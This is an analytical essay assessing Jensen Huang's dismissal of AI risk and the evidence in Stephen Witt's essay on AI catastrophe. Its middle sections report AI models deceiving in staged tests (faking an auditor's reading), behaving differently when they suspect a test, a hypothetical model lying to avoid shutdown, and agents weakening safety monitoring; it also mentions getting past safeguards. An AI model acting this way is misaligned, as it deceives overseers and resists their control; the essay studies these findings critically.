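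Huang's main example of a failed prediction is Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would replace radiologists within five years. The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026), an engineer's blog post defending Huang, argues that Hinton was wrong because he understood neural networks but not radiologists' daily work. This is a fair criticism of that forecast, but it would also apply to Huang, a chip designer, when he makes confident claims about the future of humanity.

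### Jobs and robots

Huang's optimism about AI is most developed on the subject of work. In July 2026 he told Axios (*Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026) that the idea that AI would destroy half of American jobs was also nonsense, and that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. He expects faster growth and more scientific breakthroughs, though he also told the Associated Press (*Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, 2026) that "new social norms" should accompany them.

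Huang separates the tasks in a job from its purpose. He argues that because AI reads scans faster, a hospital can treat more patients, earn more and hire more radiologists. Whether this works depends on how much of the job AI leaves to people. Say a radiologist spends 20 minutes on each scan and a hospital does 1,000 scans a week. If AI cuts the time to 10 minutes, the hospital will need more radiologists only if it does more than 2,000 scans a week. At one minute per scan, it would have to do more than 20,000. If scans took no radiologist time, the hospital would need no radiologists, however many scans it did. Calculators, Huang's own example, didn't end mathematics, but they eliminated the jobs of clerks who did sums for a living. His joke about horses has aged badly for the same reason, because AI now types well.

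Witt expects much more disruption than Huang does. When WNYC asked him which jobs AI would eliminate, he said "all of them", perhaps with an exception for live theatre. He described how Nvidia trains robots in a simulated world called Omniverse, then puts the trained software into real machines. Huang expected this to take five to ten years, and Witt guessed in April 2025 that a robot able to wash dishes without breaking them was two or three years off. Huang presents robots as a remedy for labour shortages. That is plausible for the first robots, but one that can fill a vacancy can usually also do the job of someone already employed.

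Huang cites agriculture, electricity and calculators as precedents for AI, and all three are tools. Witt told EconTalk that AI looks wonderful if it is another tool and dangerous if it is more like a new organism, since new organisms have repeatedly wiped out what was there before. He thinks most of the disagreement depends on which comparison people accept. This helps explain why Huang and Hinton talk past each other, but the Hugging Face hack fits neither comparison well, because the models involved were not organisms and still did something nobody would expect of a calculator.

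### Why he believes it

Witt's most obvious explanation is that Nvidia sells more chips if nobody slows down. But Altman and Amodei also make their living from AI and still warn about it, so commercial interest alone can't explain why Huang doesn't. Hong adds that protection against rogue agents would itself increase demand for chips. Witt also mentions pride, because Huang had fought for years to make parallel computing profitable, and he struck Witt as offended by people who deplored AI while buying his hardware.

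There is better evidence that Huang dismisses AI risk because he thinks like an engineer. He told Witt that he had never read a science-fiction book, and his answers to Klein were about isolating, testing and checking. Witt told Fortune (2025) that Huang's friends, investors and employees are also engineers, who believe they are making "the single most important technology of all time". They are unlikely to argue him out of his optimism. Still, many technical people are frightened of AI. Witt calls Hinton the godfather of AI software and Huang the godfather of its hardware. This difference may explain more than Witt suggests, because the hardware, unlike the software, does what its designers specified.

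Huang's temper explains his shouting at Witt better than it explains his dismissal of AI risk. He once screamed at his own stove, and after the interview a press officer told Witt, "That was nothing." The outburst is therefore poor evidence that Huang secretly doubts his own position.

The podcast Search Engine's *One man could slow down AI. He won’t. Why?* (2026) asks whether Huang's position reflects conviction, insulation or salesmanship. He has held it since 2023, which suggests conviction, but it also serves his interests, so his words alone can't show which motive is behind it. A decision that cost Nvidia money would be better evidence. One possible test is his statement to Klein that Nvidia would never supply computing power to systems that leave humans out of the evaluation, though this would be hard to enforce because customers decide what to run on the chips they buy.

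None of this shows that Huang is wrong. He profits from the belief that AI is safe, but he may still have good reasons for it, so his motive is only a reason to check them instead of taking his word. Huang makes the mistake of dismissing his rivals' warnings because of their motives. He told CBS that AI leaders who talk of the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Some critics do think that these leaders' safety campaigns could protect their market position, but a warning can be true even if the company giving it benefits.

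### The president's ear

Huang's opinions matter more than most because President Trump listens to him. In June 2026, Huang said that Trump "calls me in the middle of the night" (Boak, 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*). Trump also called him during a presentation to say that fears of AI doom were "a hoax", and made the same claim on social media that September.

Witt told EconTalk that Huang treats Trump as an engineering problem, studying which inputs produce which outputs and adjusting the inputs until he gets what he wants. By Witt's account, this persuaded Trump on chip sales, tariffs and visas. On AI risk, Huang may not have had to change Trump's mind, because Trump already wanted fast growth and a lead over China, and warnings about extinction get in the way of both. In public, Trump also repeats only part of what Huang says. He shares Huang's view that existing law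 is enough, but if the danger is a hoax, as Trump calls it, there is no reason for the auditors, or for labs to spend most of their effort on safety.

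## What does Witt argue in "The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World", and does the argument hold?

Witt argued that AI could destroy humanity in a guest essay for The New York Times on 10 October 2025. *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* (Witt, 2025) begins with two of the world's most cited scientists, who often work together but disagree completely about the danger. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal told Witt he had trouble sleeping because he feared an AI would engineer a lethal pathogen. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, thinks talk of extinction is ridiculous.

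Witt writes that within months of discovering nuclear fission in the late 1930s, physicists concluded that it could be used to build a bomb. AI researchers have argued for a decade without reaching a similar agreement, so he turns from philosophy to what people who test AI models have measured. Testers can get past the models' safeguards. The models sometimes deceive their users, and the length of the tasks they can complete increases every few months. Scientists have also used AI to design a virus. Witt concludes that every part of Bengio's scenario is coming into existence, and that a destructive AI is "now a concrete possibility", as the bomb was in 1939.

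The title refers to a hypothetical prompt that gives a leading model the sole aim of not being turned off. Witt expects the model to lie if necessary and find some way to succeed. He doubts that anyone will slow down to prevent this, because a lab that dominated AI software the way Nvidia dominates the hardware might win the biggest prize in the history of capitalism.

### Getting past the safeguards

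Witt's evidence on safeguards comes from Leonard Tang, whose company Haize Labs looks for ways around them so that developers can fix the weaknesses. Tang's team got AI models to produce violent videos and an incitement to violence. Witt gives no success rate, but OpenAI published some figures in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model. When OpenAI tried known tricks on the reasoning version of GPT-5, the model gave a safe answer at least 99.5 per cent of the time in each of four categories. Microsoft's testers found that attacks tailored over several messages occasionally worked, but took a lot of effort.

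A determined person can keep trying, though. If every attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made 200 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. To get help with a biological weapon, they would also have to get past two more AI systems that check the conversation, and OpenAI bans users who ask for such help. Witt is right that no filter will stop everyone. How much this matters depends on what the model can do once someone gets past the filters.

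### Deception in staged tests

Marius Hobbhahn directs Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for deception. In one of his tests, an AI advises the chief executive of an invented company that has climate targets but also wants to maximise profits. He told Witt that the AI tampers with the data to favour one goal between 1 and 5 per cent of the time. When he gave GPT-5 a single forceful goal in another test, the rate rose above 20 per cent. A pre-release version of GPT-5 was deceptive almost 30 per cent of the time.

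These numbers match those in Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. In the test with the forceful goal, the model takes a measurement and reports it to an auditor. It has information that an honest report may lead regulators to shut the organisation down. In one run, GPT-5 invented a backup refrigerator to justify a false temperature.

| Model | Average deception rate over 24 tests | False reading to the auditor, ordinary goal | False reading to the auditor, forceful goal |
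|---|---|---|---|
| o3, OpenAI's earlier model | 5.12% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 2.46% | 3% | 21% |
| GPT-5 without safety training | 28.36% | 93% | 99% |

Deception rates vary enormously from test to test. On average o3 deceived twice as often as GPT-5, yet it almost never lied to the auditor. Witt writes that a model given his imaginary prompt "would start lying about 20 percent of the time". He is applying one model's result in one test to a very different situation, so the true figure could be far lower or far higher.

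The average also depends on what counts as deception. OpenAI's system card put GPT-5's rate at about 4 per cent. Apollo later adopted a stricter definition for one test, which cut the rate in that test from 57 per cent to 2.1 per cent and the average to 2.46 per cent. Apollo designs its tests to provoke deception, so OpenAI does not expect the same rates in normal use. OpenAI's monitor flagged about 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's responses in a representative set of real conversations, but some of these cases were minor, such as leaving out a source. Witt's basic claim that models sometimes deceive people holds.

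Witt's description of the pre-release version is more doubtful. He suggests that it was an early GPT-5 without its safeguards, because engineers usually make a model helpful first and harmless later. But OpenAI says it uses custom training to make "helpful-only" versions, so that it can find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Outside biologists tested a helpful-only version dated 26 July 2025, 13 days later than the ordinary version they tested. Either way, such a model exists inside the lab, so Hobbhahn's worry that one could take control of another AI there before anyone noticed still applies.

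### Do models behave better when tested?

Hobbhahn also watched Claude, Anthropic's model, work out that an artificial task was probably a test of its ethics. Witt says AIs behave best when they suspect a test, and he mistakenly calls this sycophancy. Sycophancy means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, and OpenAI measures it separately. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness. It is a serious problem for Witt's whole approach, because tests would understate the danger of a model that behaves better when it suspects a test.

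Apollo found that GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48 per cent of runs. It recognised a test of its honesty or ethics in 14 per cent of all runs, but in only 7 per cent of the runs in which it deceived. At first, this seemed to show that GPT-5 behaved well when it noticed a test.

But the pattern could come from differences between the tests. Suppose that in an obvious test a model notices the set-up in 40 per cent of runs and never deceives, while in a subtle test it never notices and deceives in 10 per cent. Pooling the results would make awareness appear linked to honesty, although neither test shows that link on its own. Apollo looked within individual tests, found no consistent relationship and withdrew its earlier interpretation. It still can't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than elsewhere, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Witt's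 claim about GPT-5, which he stated as fact, therefore remains an open question.

### How long a task can AI complete?

Witt's evidence that A.I. models are becoming more capable comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed 50 per cent of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate the human time for each task, usually by paying people to try it. They then run the model on every task and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human time.

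A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the AI works on it. GPT-5 took about an hour to build a program that recognises monkey calls, a job that METR thinks would take an engineer six. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

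METR first put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Witt reports that horizons were doubling every seven months or so, and that METR's Chris Painter told him the recent figure was four months. Both figures hold up in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

Witt based his forecasts on the slower rate. Two doublings from August 2025 give about nine hours by October 2026, close to his forecast of eight. Just over four doublings give a 40-hour working week around the start of 2028, when he expected it. At Painter's rate, the figure would reach 40 hours in December 2026.

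Painter's rate was much closer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, so AI probably passed Witt's eight-hour mark about eight months early. METR published its latest figures that November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is 3.6 months. Witt's forecast was about a year too cautious, though it probably seemed alarmist to many readers.

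The trend is more reliable than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

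Witt also treats a doubling of the time horizon as a doubling of capability, which it isn't. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

### Tests and real work

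METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and AI does much worse on messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. For September 2026, the projection was 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate (about 12 minutes). Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

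This gap matters for Bengio's scenario because developing a pathogen is slow, physical work in which a wrong decision may not show up for weeks. That makes it more like the tasks AI does badly than like METR's software problems. But the gap doesn't guarantee safety, since a model that fails most of the time can still succeed once.

Faster progress in AI research would make the rest of Witt's argument more urgent. Hobbhahn described to him a loop in which AIs build better AIs until a lab has one it can't control. In October 2025 this was speculation. A year later METR examined Anthropic from the inside. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for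 most of the speed-up. The loop has therefore begun in a weak form, with people still involved. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

### The virus and the biological tests

The biological part of the essay is the weakest. Witt says that Bengio's pathogen is "no longer a hypothetical" because scientists at Stanford reported in September 2025 that they had used AI to design a virus. That virus infects the bacterium *E. coli*, and viruses of this kind don't infect human cells. The scientists hoped to use it against infections. The result does show that AI can help design a working virus, which is a real step towards the danger Bengio fears. But a pandemic virus would also have to infect people, spread between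 them and overcome their immunity, and the scientists couldn't have learned how to achieve any of this from bacteria. Witt also writes that GPT-5 can "design novel forms of life", but his only example is the Stanford virus, and he doesn't say that GPT-5 designed it.

Witt reports that OpenAI listed GPT-5's biological risk as high, and he fairly quotes its explanation that this was a precaution. In OpenAI's safety rules, "high" is the threshold for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached this threshold, but thought it was close and wanted the safeguards in place. Witt overstates OpenAI's position when he later writes that "even OpenAI seems to agree" about the threat to life on Earth, because OpenAI was taking a precaution against a much smaller danger.

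Witt also names the wrong tester. He says Gryphon Scientific "conducted the bio-risk analysis for OpenAI" and that the firm declined to comment. Gryphon had helped write questions, but OpenAI ran its own tests and SecureBio ran the external ones. The consulting firm Deloitte had bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets more than a year before GPT-5 came out (Deloitte, 2024).

SecureBio's results are more informative than the label. GPT-5 scored 41 per cent on a difficult virology test, compared with 23 per cent for human experts, but was no better overall than o3. With its safeguards on, GPT-5 refused every request in the longer and more practical tests. The version without safeguards did slightly worse than people at programming a laboratory robot. In another SecureBio assessment, an unreleased model outscored every human expert, but its results on practical tasks were strong but less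 conclusive. Knowledge is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, and the remaining difficulty is mostly the laboratory work.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Witt has good evidence for each ability, but he found them in different systems. Tang got past the safeguards of one model, Hobbhahn caught other models being deceptive, and the Stanford scientists used AI to design their virus but made the important decisions themselves. Witt's scenario requires a single model to have all these abilities, along with a laboratory and enough time before anyone stops it.

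Suppose, for illustration, that the scenario needs five steps and each has a 20 per cent chance once the previous one has happened. A single attempt would then have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of success, but if 1,000 people tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 27 per cent. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because an obstacle that stops one person, such as the lack of a laboratory, would stop most of the others. The risk therefore depends on how hard the hardest step is, and Witt offers the least evidence about that step.

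Witt also doesn't estimate the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. He writes that it "definitely could" if it had a pathogen laboratory, the wrong safety guidelines and "enough intelligence". Hardly anyone would deny this, since "enough intelligence" means as much as it would need. Huang, who regards AI safety as mainly an engineering problem, and LeCun could both accept the claim and still think that such a system will never exist or that its makers will control it.

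The comparison with fission has the same difficulty. By 1939 physicists knew that a splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others, so they could begin to calculate what a bomb would need. AI researchers have no such theory for working out how capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe. Witt introduces fission as an example of the agreement that AI lacks, and his experts still disagree at the end. Sydney Von Arx of METR sees a good chance that things will turn out fine and a good chance that they will turn out "extremely not fine". Tang isn't worried about runaway superintelligence and is more concerned that AI is "sometimes too dumb to understand what it's doing".

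A modest version of Witt's conclusion still holds. The abilities he describes are real, and the one he measured best has grown faster than he predicted. That is a good reason to prepare for a catastrophe, even though it doesn't show how likely one is.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind Witt's essay. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre, summarises their view that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, and that both utopians and pessimists wrongly treat it as a separate species. They expect its effects to arrive gradually and would prepare for disasters by making society more resilient. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence will do harm if AI turns out to be normal.

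METR's figures don't refute this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say it is strange that readers came round to their view after GPT-5 disappointed them, because the thesis was never about one model. By the same reasoning, one impressive model doesn't count against it. But this also makes the thesis hard to test, and they admit it can seem almost tautological. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by AI's poor results on METR's open-ended tasks.

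The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. The LessWrong version, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike any before it.

Witt could better reply that his scenario doesn't depend on gradual adoption. One reckless user needs only a model and a laboratory, even if a hospital may take ten years to reorganise around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred remedy would still help, since a society that detects outbreaks early and makes vaccines quickly is safer from an engineered virus whether or not AI is a normal technology.

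### The remedies

Witt's experts suggested three remedies, one of which is insurance against AI failures. Rune Kvist, who runs the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests how often a system goes wrong and then sells cover for the losses, for instance if a customer service bot hands out a million refunds. This gives companies a financial reason to use safer systems. Kvist was already selling this insurance when Witt wrote, but insuring researchers against accidentally creating a virus was only an ambition. Insurers rely on data about past losses, which become outdated quickly when time horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year.

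Painter imagined an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. Its inspectors would see models during development, because a few weeks' access before release is too late. METR made the same point about GPT-5, saying that if it had found serious dangers from the model's use inside the lab, the best time to act would already have passed. Painter called the idea "very far-fetched", since the US and China would have to agree to it, and there is still no such agency. The closest existing arrangement is METR's voluntary work with Anthropic, which falls well short because Anthropic decided what the public could read, even though METR got unusually deep access.

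Bengio thinks today's safeguards are much weaker than the models they restrain. His technical proposal is to reverse this by first building a powerful, completely honest AI that all other agents must submit to. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to work on it. Labs already use AI to check AI, but the checker is often weaker than the model it checks. METR, for example, used a monitor based on o4-mini, a smaller and older model, to search 789 of GPT-5's test runs for signs of deliberate underperformance. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Bengio's overseer would therefore have to be not only honest but also impossible for the agents under it to switch off.
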